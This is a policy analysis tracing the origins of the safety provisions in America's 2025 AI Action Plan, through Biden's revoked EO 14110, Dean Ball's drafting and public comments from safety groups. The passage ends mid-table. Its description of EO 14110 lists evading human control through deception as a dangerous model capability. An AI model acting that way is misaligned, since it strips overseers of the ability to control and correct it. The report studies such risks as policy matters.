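# Where the safety provisions in America's AI Action Plan (2025) came from

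## The plan, the policies it replaced and the safety items it kept

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, lists what federal agencies should do to keep the United States ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns cutting regulation, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. About a quarter of its recommendations would help the government or AI developers find, understand or reduce severe risks from advanced AI. These include testing whether the most capable models could help people make weapons, checking orders of custom DNA, researching why models behave as they do, and protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage. Several of the recommendations resemble tasks in an AI safety order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked on the day he returned to office.

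### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It stands until a president revokes it, and it can bind private companies only where the law already gives the president that power. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its eight guiding principles covered safety and security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

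The fourth section dealt with severe risks and based its rules for companies on a category called the "dual-use foundation model". The term covered a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The section gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A looser and now more common term is "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time.

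Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, companies developing dual-use foundation models had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how the companies guarded them, and the results of red-team tests. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. Red-teaming is structured, usually adversarial testing for flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report those clusters. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days at full capacity to perform 10²⁶ operations. The section did not require companies to obtain a licence or wait for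 approval before releasing a model.

The rest of the section mostly assigned tasks to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards laboratory inside the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Energy Department had to plan tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to design a framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are, to keep dangerous sequences from people who might misuse them. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. The section also called for the National Security Memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024, which gave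 agencies further tasks in testing and protecting frontier models.

### The revocation and the order for a new plan

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in a general order rescinding many of Biden's actions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It declared a policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It gave the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this, so national security staff had a formal role in the plan from the beginning.

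The new order also required the same three officials to review every action agencies had taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify those that were, or might be, "inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the policy of dominance. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended its instructions, but the guidelines, offices and working habits that had grown out of them could survive if nobody judged them an obstacle. Under that test, compulsory reports from companies were a much more obvious candidate for removal than a government team that measures whether a chatbot can help build a weapon.

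### What deregulation meant

Early coverage described the plan mainly as deregulation. Steakin (2025), in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, reported a push for dominance through "sweeping deregulation". A contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* called the plan "largely aimed at stripping away regulations".

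The plan's first section, on red tape, makes five recommendations. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending and rules, would work with all agencies to revise or repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI. It would also ensure that agencies with AI-related funds consider a state's AI laws when deciding where money goes, and limit funding where those laws might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfere with its own duties. The government would also review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations, along with its past orders and settlements, and seek to modify or set aside those that unduly burden AI innovation.

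The White House hedged on state AI laws. It wanted to keep federal AI money from states with "burdensome" rules, but said Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold innovation back too much. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan*, an analysis from a policy institute that favours light regulation, notes that this stops short of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The administration went further in December 2025, when Trump issued an order, published in the Federal Register (2025), that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funds to states whose AI laws it found onerous.

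The administration deregulated AI by withdrawing federal rules that bind private developers and users, and by increasingly pressing states not to write their own. This did not commit the government to stop studying the dangers of AI. The plan's safety items therefore conflict with deregulation less than they first appear to, because nearly all of them give work to agencies and leave developers free to decline. But this compatibility doesn't explain why the plan includes the items, since the administration could as easily have left them out.

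### The plan's form and legal standing

The plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation (15 sections), building infrastructure (8), and leading in international diplomacy and security (7). Each section explains its reasoning in a paragraph or more, then lists "Recommended Policy Actions" as bullet points. Press reports put the total number of actions at more than 90. American Action Forum counts 103, which matches the number of printed bullets (58, 29 and 16 by pillar), although one bullet on evaluations appears word for word in two sections.

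None of the bullets has the force of law, even those that begin with "require" or "mandate". McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* describes the contents as "nonbinding policy goals". To take effect, a recommendation needs an agency to act under its existing powers, a further order from the president, or a statute. The plan also provides no new money. Several items urge agencies to "invest", but only Congress can appropriate federal funds, and *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the proposals are limited to tools the federal government already has. In January 2026, *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's charter for a hearing with OSTP director Michael Kratsios, still included the question of how Congress could support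 the plan's implementation.

On the day the plan was published, Trump signed three executive orders to put parts of it into practice. According to CSET, they dealt with permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and perceived ideological bias in models that the government buys. None of them dealt with the safety items. Inclusion in the plan is therefore of modest value to a safety item. Agencies can see what the White House favours, and officials can cite the item when they ask for staff or funds, but an agency that ignores it breaks no law.

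### The safety-relevant provisions

In this report, a provision is safety-relevant if it would help the government or developers find, understand or reduce severe risks from advanced AI, whatever reason the White House gives for it. The plan has 26 such provisions, counting the repeated bullet once, and they fall into four groups.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the table is the NIST unit that was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds long-range research for the military. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output. Control is research into how to keep a system within the limits its operators set. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

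| Group | Provision | Agency named | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Publish guidelines for agencies to evaluate AI systems themselves | NIST, including CAISI | I |
| Evaluation | Develop the science of measuring and evaluating models | NIST, Energy, National Science Foundation (NSF), other science agencies | I |
| Evaluation | Hold meetings at least twice a year to share evaluation methods | CAISI | I |
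| Evaluation | Invest in testbeds for piloting AI in secure, real-world settings | Energy, NSF | I |
| Evaluation | Convene the NIST AI Consortium on measurement methods | Commerce | I |
| Evaluation | Test frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers | CAISI, with agencies expert in weapons and cyber risks | III |
| Evaluation | Assess adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other weaknesses | CAISI, with national security agencies | III |
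| Evaluation | Recruit leading AI researchers into government | NIST and CAISI, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies | III |
| Evaluation | Build and update national security evaluations (repeated under biosecurity) | CAISI, national security agencies | III |
| Biosecurity | Require federally funded research institutions to use DNA and RNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement | None | III |
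| Biosecurity | Arrange data sharing among suppliers to spot fraudulent or malicious customers | OSTP | III |
| Interpretability, control, robustness | Launch a technology development programme on all three | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | I |
| Interpretability, control, robustness | Give all three priority in the next national AI research plan | None here; OSTP leads the research plan | I |
| Interpretability, control, robustness | Run a hackathon to test AI systems for transparency, control and security flaws | Defense, Energy, CAISI, Homeland Security, NSF | I |
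| Security | Help developers protect AI from hackers, insiders and other threats | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies | I |
| Security | Keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure | None | II |
| Security | Write technical standards for high-security AI data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST including CAISI | II |
| Security | Move more agencies to classified computing for AI | None | II |
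| Security | Set up a centre for sharing information on AI security threats | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director | II |
| Security | Guide companies on responding to AI-specific weaknesses | Homeland Security | II |
| Security | Pass known AI vulnerabilities from agencies to companies | None | II |
| Security | Refine the military's responsible-AI frameworks and toolkits | Defense, with NIST and the Director of National Intelligence | II |
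| Security | Publish an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance | Director of National Intelligence, with Defense and CAISI | II |
| Security | Bring AI into the standards and practices of incident-response teams | NIST, including CAISI | II |
| Security | Add AI to the federal cyber incident playbooks, with CAISI among the bodies to consult | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (owner of the playbooks) | II |
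| Security | Encourage responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information | Defense, Homeland Security, Director of National Intelligence | II |

The count includes items that are only partly about safety. The testbeds, for instance, serve partly to bring products to market, and the military's toolkits cover much besides severe risk. A stricter count might keep eleven items: the four on evaluation in Pillar III, the two on biosecurity, the three on interpretability and related topics, the help for developers in protecting their systems, and the data-centre standards. The table omits the plan's export controls on advanced chips because the White House presents them as a way to deny computing power to adversaries, and they do little to help anyone find or understand a risk. One could still argue for including them.

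CAISI has a role in 14 of the 26. It began under Biden as a "safety" institute, so it is striking that an administration that had just revoked Biden's order gave it so much new work.

The White House justifies these items mostly on national security grounds. It wants frontier models tested because dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess. It wants interpretability research because officials cannot safely use a system in defence, or wherever lives are at stake, if they cannot predict its behaviour. The biosecurity section is about "malicious actors" who might make pathogens. Only in the introduction does the White House go further, promising to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The Congressional Research Service sees the same shift across Trump's later AI policy, from "safety", meaning giving models human values, to "security",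 meaning protecting them from attack.

Some of the tasks changed little between the two administrations. Biden's Executive Order 14110 already included Energy Department testbeds, evaluations for weapons risk and DNA screening as a condition of research grants. The plan is stricter on screening in one respect. Biden's order allowed a supplier's attestation as a way to show compliance, whereas the plan recommends enforcement in place of "voluntary attestation".

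### What the plan leaves out

The compulsory reports are gone, and nothing in the plan replaces them. Agencies will work with developers as partners, and the plan specifies no consequence for a company that refuses to take part. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, accordingly classes the plan as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector. The only condition the White House would place specifically on frontier developers is that those who want federal contracts keep their models free of "top-down ideological bias". The DNA screening rule would bind research institutions that take federal money rather than AI developers.

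The plan includes neither licensing nor mandatory testing before release. It also does not specify what should happen if CAISI tests a model and finds that it gives real help to a bomb-maker. The closest it comes to regulation is suggesting that regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" in applying existing law. Its list of national security risks omits evasion of human control, one of the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use model, although the plan does recommend research on control.

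The plan also lacks a general risk-based framework, meaning rules that focus on the uses of AI most likely to do harm, such as hiring, lending or criminal justice. American Action Forum, which welcomed the plan, says it is "not a framework" and that only Congress can establish a durable one. CSET considers the plan's silence on immigration its most notable omission, because many organisations that commented in advance, including Google, had stressed that immigration was important for attracting AI talent.

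Ten months after the plan appeared, the administration still preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the government 30 days' access to certain advanced models before wider release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service says the arrangement stops short of licensing or required preclearance. It also mentions an exception, in which the administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

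### Who put the safety items there

There are four competing explanations for how the safety items got into the plan. Safety groups, meaning organisations outside government and industry that work largely on severe risks from AI or biotechnology, may have supplied them through the public comments the government invited in February 2025. CSET says the plan incorporates many recommendations from the more than 10,000 responses. Advocates may have succeeded by presenting safety as a national security issue, which gave a deregulating White House its own reason to want the same measures. Agencies and AI companies may have sought the items for their own purposes, the agencies partly through clearance, the stage at which each agency consents to the parts of a White House document that concern it. Or the plan's lead drafter may have believed in these measures before taking the job.

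The explanations can all be partly true, which makes it hard to tell whether policy advocacy works. Suppose a safety group asked for DNA screening in its comment, and the plan then recommended it. The group got what it wanted, but the plan might have been the same without its request. If OSTP officials who had worked on screening for years would have written the same bullet anyway, the comment changed nothing, even if it would have been enough on its own to produce the recommendation. A donor who gives the comment full credit will pay for more comments. If the credit belongs to the drafter's earlier convictions, or to officials who stayed on after the change of administration, the money might be better spent helping people with technical knowledge into government posts, or persuading future officials years before they hold office.

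## How the plan was drafted and what its lead drafter brought to it

Most of what the public knows about the drafting of the AI Action Plan comes from Dean Ball, the policy analyst who led the writing. He joined OSTP in April 2025 as senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology and left in August, about three weeks after the plan's release. He described the work at length in three interviews and an essay. Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview for a newsletter about how government works, concentrates on procedure. Ball recorded Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast episode for the legal publication Lawfare, on his last day in the job. The Cognitive Revolution's interview, *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, and the essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, give more detail on timing.

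### Who held the pen

The White House gave OSTP the lead on the plan on the second or third day of the administration, Ball told Statecraft. The office has little formal power, since it cannot order agencies to act and does not control their budgets. But it held what Washington calls the pen, meaning control of the plan's text. Agencies comment on a draft, some of their requests conflict, and the person with the pen decides between them. Ball says he was that person for the vast majority of the process. In Hyperdimensional he goes a little further and says he held the pen from blank page to finished document, but adds that he was far from the sole author.

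OSTP was also small. Ball puts it at 25 or 30 people when he left, and former staff had told him it had about 150 under Biden. He told Frazier and colleagues that so few people are in the room at the White House that an adviser who knows a subject well may be the best-placed expert on it. One adviser's opinions could therefore shape the text more than in a larger office with a separate team for each subject.

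### The order of events

OSTP announced its request for information (RFI), which sought public comments on the plan, on 6 February 2025, according to *Request for Information*, a page of advice to commenters from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The comment period ended on 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses. OSTP published them on 24 April, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

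Ball's exact starting date is less clear. He told The Cognitive Revolution that by late April he had been in the job for two or three weeks, which puts his arrival in the first half of that month.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Trump orders an AI action plan within 180 days | Executive Order 14179 |
| 6 February | RFI opens | CAIDP |
| February | Ball, still outside government, writes notes that he later calls close to the plan | The Cognitive Revolution |
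| 15 March | RFI closes | NITRD |
| First half of April | Ball joins OSTP | Inferred from The Cognitive Revolution |
| 24 April | OSTP publishes the comments | Mondaq |
| Late April or early May | Ball completes the first draft | Frazier and colleagues |
| Late May | Marco Rubio reorganises the National Security Council | Statecraft |
| About late June | White House offices receive the whole plan | Statecraft |
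| 23 July | The White House releases the plan | The plan itself |

Ball wrote most of the first draft in his first two weeks or so. He told Statecraft that the late April text was about 75% similar to the published one, and gave The Cognitive Revolution a range of two thirds to 75%. He compared the early draft to a blurred photograph that agencies' comments later brought into focus. These estimates agree, but they all come from Ball within a few weeks, and OSTP has not published the April draft.

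### Clearance in pieces

In a normal White House policy process, every agency with a stake takes part and sees the full draft. Ball followed that process for the executive orders that accompanied the plan. Because the plan itself is not binding, he could design a lighter process for it, which he checked with his superiors.

Ball divided the draft by objective and sent the reasoning and list of actions for each one to the agencies mentioned there and to any others he thought had a stake. An agency named in only one of five actions still received all five. The Commerce Department appears so often in the plan that it saw nearly all of it. He told Statecraft that this amounted to 20 or perhaps 40 separate clearance processes running in parallel. Offices inside the White House received the complete text about a month before release and could comment on any part. Other agencies saw the complete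 text only at the last minute and had to approve only the bullets that concerned them.

Ball wanted to avoid leaks, delays and objections from officials whose background he did not know. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a lot of good ideas might have died if everyone in government had commented on everything. Limiting who could comment probably reduced opposition to the safety items, since an official in an unrelated department who regarded AI safety as a progressive cause had no formal chance to object to the interpretability programme.

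Commerce had that chance as CAISI's parent department. Although the DNA screening requirement mentions no agency, Commerce would also have seen it under Ball's rule because another bullet in the same section gives work to CAISI.

Some exchanges with agencies fixed technical mistakes or cut an action down to fit the available staff and money, but Ball told Frazier and colleagues that others were about whether to take the action at all. He also said that every agency wanted a mention in every bullet. The long lists of agencies attached to some provisions are therefore weak evidence of who thought of them, since an agency's name may have been added during clearance, well after the idea was proposed.

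Ball also tried to anticipate agencies' objections to a bullet before they read it. He described ideas to a chatbot in general terms and asked it to simulate a meeting with, for example, a veteran agency lawyer. Large language models are not allowed on White House computers, and he says no AI system wrote, edited or saw any of the plan before its release.

### What the dates allow

All of the comments had reached OSTP by mid-March, before Ball arrived there and some weeks before he began the draft, so a provision could have come from a safety group's comment. Ball read many of the comments and says some were extremely useful.

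The comments are a much less likely source for anything already in his February notes. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he made these notes while drafting something for the RFI and, on rereading them, found them "pretty close" to the plan. I would not put much weight on this remark alone, because it leaves out which topics the notes covered. Notes could resemble a plan of 103 actions in their main headings without mentioning DNA screening.

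Clearance started from an existing draft, so it could explain only later changes. If between a quarter and a third of the text changed after April, those changes could include all 26 safety provisions, which make up about a quarter of the plan. Ball's comparison with a blurred photograph suggests that agencies mostly refined what was already there. Without the April text, though, his percentages do not establish that any particular safety provision was in the first draft.

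About a month after the first draft, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also the president's national security adviser, reorganised the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. The reorganisation may have affected what happened to any safety items in that draft, but it came too late to explain why they were there. Ball told Statecraft that much of the technology work the NSC had shared with OSTP then passed to OSTP by default, and that anything vaguely related to AI passed to him. He thought this strengthened OSTP inside the White House but weakened it in dealing with agencies, because the NSC no longer joined it in pressing them. Security staff at the NSC who wanted model testing in the plan probably had their best chance before late May.

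Lobbying could still have influenced the plan after the first draft, through the agencies, other White House offices or Ball himself. He says he met hundreds of people from outside government, and possibly more than a thousand, in the run-up to the plan. The dates therefore do not rule out any of the four explanations, but they make it unlikely that agencies' comments during clearance, or advocacy in June, produced the plan's basic design.

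### Ball's views before he joined

Ball had worked at policy think tanks for about ten years when he launched his newsletter in January 2024 to write about AI full time. He later became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He became known as an early critic of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The host of a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with global problems, describes Ball as very sceptical of most proposals for governing AI, but says he takes seriously the possibility that AI will upend society.

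Ball was reading AI companies' safety documents more than a year before he joined the government. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, recalls a message from Ball, sent around the time he started his newsletter, asking whether two of OpenAI's positions contradicted each other. The company planned to have AI systems do much of its alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, but it also listed autonomous models among the leading sources of catastrophic risk.

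Soon after the November 2024 presidential election, Ball published a post called "Here's what I think we should do". He says that people he knew who were about to join the administration then contacted him, and that he eventually spoke with Michael Kratsios, whom Trump had chosen to run OSTP. Kratsios asked whether he would join the government. Finding an administrative way to hire him took several months, and Ball was not sure it would happen until the last week or two.

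Ball's fullest argument about safety from that period is Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, which Statecraft also dates to November 2024. He argued that the Biden administration had tied severe AI risks to so many other causes that focused technical work became almost impossible. His main example was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that advises companies to consult a long list of groups about matters from equity to the environment. He complained that this approach had turned many Republicans against AI safety altogether and led some to want the AI Safety Institute abolished.

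Ball proposed instead that the government treat catastrophic risk as a scientific question that does not yet justify strict regulation. It should "hire good technical talent and let them cook", build mature partnerships with the leading AI companies, and take the study of interpretability and alignment seriously. He presented this as an opportunity Republicans might take if persuaded, and said explicitly that he was not predicting they would.

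### An article with a safety researcher

A month earlier, Ball had made more specific proposals with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The two still disagreed about SB 1047 but had found in private conversation that they agreed on much else. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Time, 2024), they argued that the public could not decide how to govern AI systems without knowing what companies were building.

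Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose when they first observed a major new capability in a model under development, possibly through the AI Safety Institute and without naming the company. Developers would publish the goals and principles on which they train their models, as well as safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law would have legal protection. Ball and Kokotajlo did not want regulators to approve the safety cases, and they said each of the four measures could begin as a voluntary commitment.

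The table matches the proposals in both pieces with the plan.

| Ball's earlier proposal | Published in | Closest item in the plan | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire technical experts to work on AI risk | Hyperdimensional | Recruit leading AI researchers into NIST, Energy, Defense and the intelligence agencies | Close |
| Form partnerships with frontier AI companies | Hyperdimensional | CAISI tests frontier models in partnership with developers | Close in aim, but the essay does not specify testing for weapons or cyber risks |
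| Study interpretability and alignment | Hyperdimensional | DARPA programme, research-plan priority and hackathon | Close on interpretability; the plan adds control and robustness |
| Disclose major new capabilities | Time | None | No match |
| Publish training goals | Time | None | No match |
| Publish safety cases | Time | None | No match |
| Protect whistleblowers | Time | None | No match |

The plan's overlap with the November essay on interpretability and technical hiring is evidence of Ball's influence, since deregulation did not require either. Two other similarities are weaker evidence. Both documents generally favour technical work by government and voluntary cooperation by companies, but almost any drafter would have avoided mandates in a plan written to implement Executive Order 14179. The plan also recommends removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change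 from the NIST framework, which Ball had criticised, but many Republicans shared his complaint.

The two pieces do not mention DNA synthesis screening or standards for high-security data centres, so they don't support the idea that Ball brought those provisions with him. His most specific safety proposals, the four in *Time*, are missing from the plan. The closest thing to them may be the order on ideological bias in government AI, which Trump signed the day the plan was released. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that the order was meant to draw out information about how companies handle questions of values when they develop models.

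Ball published almost every week before he joined OSTP, so these two pieces are only a sample of his views. Other posts may match particular provisions more closely.

### Whether safety researchers influenced Ball

If Ball's own views explain some of the safety items, where he got those views still matters, because anyone who persuaded him of them before he drafted the plan also influenced it.

He clearly knew safety researchers well. He and Kokotajlo also discussed their proposals in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, and Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* describes both men as part of a growing coalition for transparency. In late November 2024, Ball (2024) announced on Bluesky that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had written a comment on the European Union's draft code of practice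 for general-purpose AI.

None of this shows that they changed his mind. The *Time* article describes two people discovering that they already agreed about some things. Ball also told Frazier and colleagues that he entered AI policy partly because he feared that people would build a political agenda into AI systems. Someone with that fear soon wants to know what values a model has and what happens inside it, which are questions for alignment and interpretability research. He could have come to support interpretability that way, without a safety group's help.

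I suspect these contacts mattered more for detail than for direction. The *Time* proposals use concepts from safety research, such as safety cases, and I doubt Ball would have written them without spending time with people in that field. But those proposals did not make it into the plan.

### The case for the drafter's influence

Several facts support the fourth explanation, that the safety items came from the drafter's own convictions. Ball told Statecraft that he had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined the White House. This is plausible given the pace he describes in Hyperdimensional. An adviser had perhaps 20 or 30 minutes for a complicated request on the first day, and about ten by the second week. He advises anyone taking a policy job in government to arrive with ideas already developed. He wrote the first draft of the plan in about two weeks, so he would have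 had to rely heavily on what he already thought.

He then kept control of the text while others commented on it. He told Frazier and colleagues that everything he personally "deeply, deeply cared about and pushed for" made it into the plan. He also said that some items outsiders might expect to have been difficult were easy because the relevant agency turned out to care about them too.

Ball went further about eleven months after the release, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He said that, unlike most of Washington, he had expected models with frightening cyber capabilities by late 2025 or early 2026, and models with dangerous biological capabilities soon after. He had therefore written both for the officials of 2025 and for the same officials in the near future, when they would be more convinced that AI was approaching human-level ability across most tasks and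 might reread the plan and understand it differently. If he was thinking this way in April 2025, some of the safety items were preparations for risks he took more seriously than his colleagues did.

He became the lead drafter partly by luck. If the paperwork had failed, someone else would have written the draft. Few other candidates acceptable to the administration had written about interpretability and alignment, so a replacement might well have given those subjects less space.

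### Weak points in the account

The claim that nothing important was left out covers only what Ball pushed for, and an experienced drafter does not push for things he expects to lose. In the later interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said the plan had been relatively silent on AI governance, a large part of his work before and after his time in government. One reason he gave was the "tough Overton window" in the administration, meaning that his colleagues would have considered only a narrow range of ideas acceptable. The other was that governance ideally needs legislation, and the plan was limited to what the executive branch could do.

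The second reason only partly explains the absence of the *Time* proposals. New legal protection for whistleblowers would probably need a statute. But Ball and Kokotajlo had said that companies could adopt their measures voluntarily, and the plan, which includes many voluntary partnerships, could have encouraged developers to publish safety cases. So political limits probably kept out some of what Ball believed. The plan's safety items seem to combine the views of his that the administration would tolerate with any ideas he took from other people.

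Ball took a good deal from other people. He told Frazier and colleagues that he had been a relatively narrow AI policy scholar who wrote mainly about liability, transparency, AI in science and, to a lesser extent, manufacturing. He did not list biosecurity or data-centre security. In Hyperdimensional he says he filled gaps in his knowledge with intensive research during those first weeks, and he could draw on commenters, agencies and earlier government documents. I therefore find the fourth explanation most convincing for interpretability and technical hiring, reasonable for model testing, and weak for DNA screening and data-centre security.

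Relying on one witness is also a problem. Ball has an obvious interest in a plan that many people praised, although he is fairly careful to share the credit. He told Frazier and colleagues that he could repeat what he had said in discussions of the plan but not what others had said. Even if he is completely honest, listeners therefore hear a lot about his contribution and very little about theirs.

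Ball says little in the Statecraft interview about some officials senior to him. He was not one of the three officials whom Executive Order 14179 made responsible for the plan. The interview does not mention David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, or Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, and it mentions Rubio mainly as the person who reorganised the NSC. Any of them could have asked for a safety item, or agreed to one that Ball expected them to refuse, and his account would not show it.

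Kratsios may matter most, because he ran OSTP, recruited Ball and was his superior throughout the drafting. By the time Ball started work, Ball's essay on safety and his article with Kokotajlo had been public for months. If Kratsios knew these views and considered them an advantage, he might otherwise have looked for another drafter with similar views, and Ball's personal influence would be smaller than it appears. If Kratsios hired him mainly because Ball opposed SB 1047 or writes well, the safety items owe more to Ball himself.

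## The case that safety groups' comments supplied the provisions

When Dean Ball began the first draft, he needed other people's ideas, especially on biosecurity and data-centre security. OSTP had already received thousands of public comments, some from organisations that had published proposals on the subjects he knew least about.

### The 10,068 responses

The 10,068 responses are those that remained after NITRD removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. The most detailed breakdown comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and innovation policy think tank, which launched a searchable database five days after OSTP released the comments. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes 9,313 of the submissions, or about 93%, to individuals. Around 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, and many were about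 the effects on artists. More than 90% were extremely short and had no substantive policy content.

That leaves 755 submissions. IFP kept 721 of them, all from organisations, because it judged these most likely to contain substantive policy ideas. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations, an average of about 6.6 per organisation. It then tagged each recommendation with one or more of 20 topics and noted which agency would have to act. The table shows the eight topics for which IFP published totals.

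| Topic | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 | Requests closest to the plan's safety items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% | None listed |
| Security | 721 | 15% | Research on protecting model weights; security standards for frontier AI companies |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% | Hiring AI specialists into government |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% | Standard risk evaluations; interpretability research; a well-funded government testing team |
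| Government procurement | 476 | 10% | Testing models before agencies buy them |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% | Defence funding for robustness and explainability |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% | None listed |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% | Evaluating the risks of open models |

Requests for evidence about risks were therefore fairly common among organisations. Frontier AI developers tended to avoid the subject, so most of the 605 probably came from other commenters. Not all of these were safety groups, since the total also covers universities, trade bodies and anyone else whose recommendation received the tag.

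The numbers are rough in other ways too. IFP doesn't report checking how accurately its AI system extracted or tagged the recommendations. The topic totals overlap because a recommendation can have several tags, and organisations that made more recommendations count for more. IFP also grouped mandatory and voluntary versions of some ideas together, for example in a cluster about "requiring/allowing" companies and researchers to disclose security breaches. The total for security recommendations equals the number of organisations, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

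The database could have helped OSTP find proposals, which was one of IFP's aims in building it. It appeared on 29 April, around the time Ball was finishing his first draft, so it could more easily have influenced the revisions than the draft itself.

### What safety groups asked for

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigns for federal safeguards on AI. In its comment of 14 March, ARI (2025) made 26 recommendations under three headings taken from Trump's January order: national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness. Many had little to do with severe risks and covered drug discovery, substitutes for rare-earth metals, vocational training and faster permits for data centres. On severe risks, ARI argued that the most plausible catastrophes of the next four years would involve biology or cyberattacks. It wanted the government to strengthen the AI Safety Institute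 (AISI), keep the existing framework for DNA synthesis screening, and have intelligence agencies help frontier companies protect their research and model weights.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is only partly a safety group, since it works on science policy in general. Its comment, *Securing American AI Leadership* (2025), makes 22 recommendations, on subjects from teacher recruitment to energy forecasting. The first is a national initiative on AI explainability, which FAS compared to the Human Genome Project. OSTP would coordinate the work and DARPA would lead the research, building on a programme it had run from 2017 to 2021. NIST would develop benchmarks, the National Science Foundation would fund universities, and the Energy Department would contribute computing power. FAS also wanted a programme to evaluate the biological capabilities of AI research tools, continued support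 for AISI, and an early-warning system through which developers could confidentially report dangerous new capabilities.

A third comment came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies the security implications of advanced AI. According to its *Shaping America's AI Future* (2025), IAPS asked for standards to make American AI secure and reliable, controls to keep advanced chips from adversaries, and a government better able to notice and respond to new capabilities. The last request included standards for evaluating what new systems mean for national security.

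The Center for AI Policy, a research organisation, called current AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable" and urged the administration to introduce third-party national security audits for advanced systems, according to GovTech's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*.

The table sets the main requests about severe risks beside the plan.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
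|---|---|---|
| Keep and strengthen AISI | ARI, FAS | Included, as CAISI |
| Have AISI evaluate foreign models | ARI | Included |
| Develop evaluations for national security risks | IAPS, FAS (biology) | Included |
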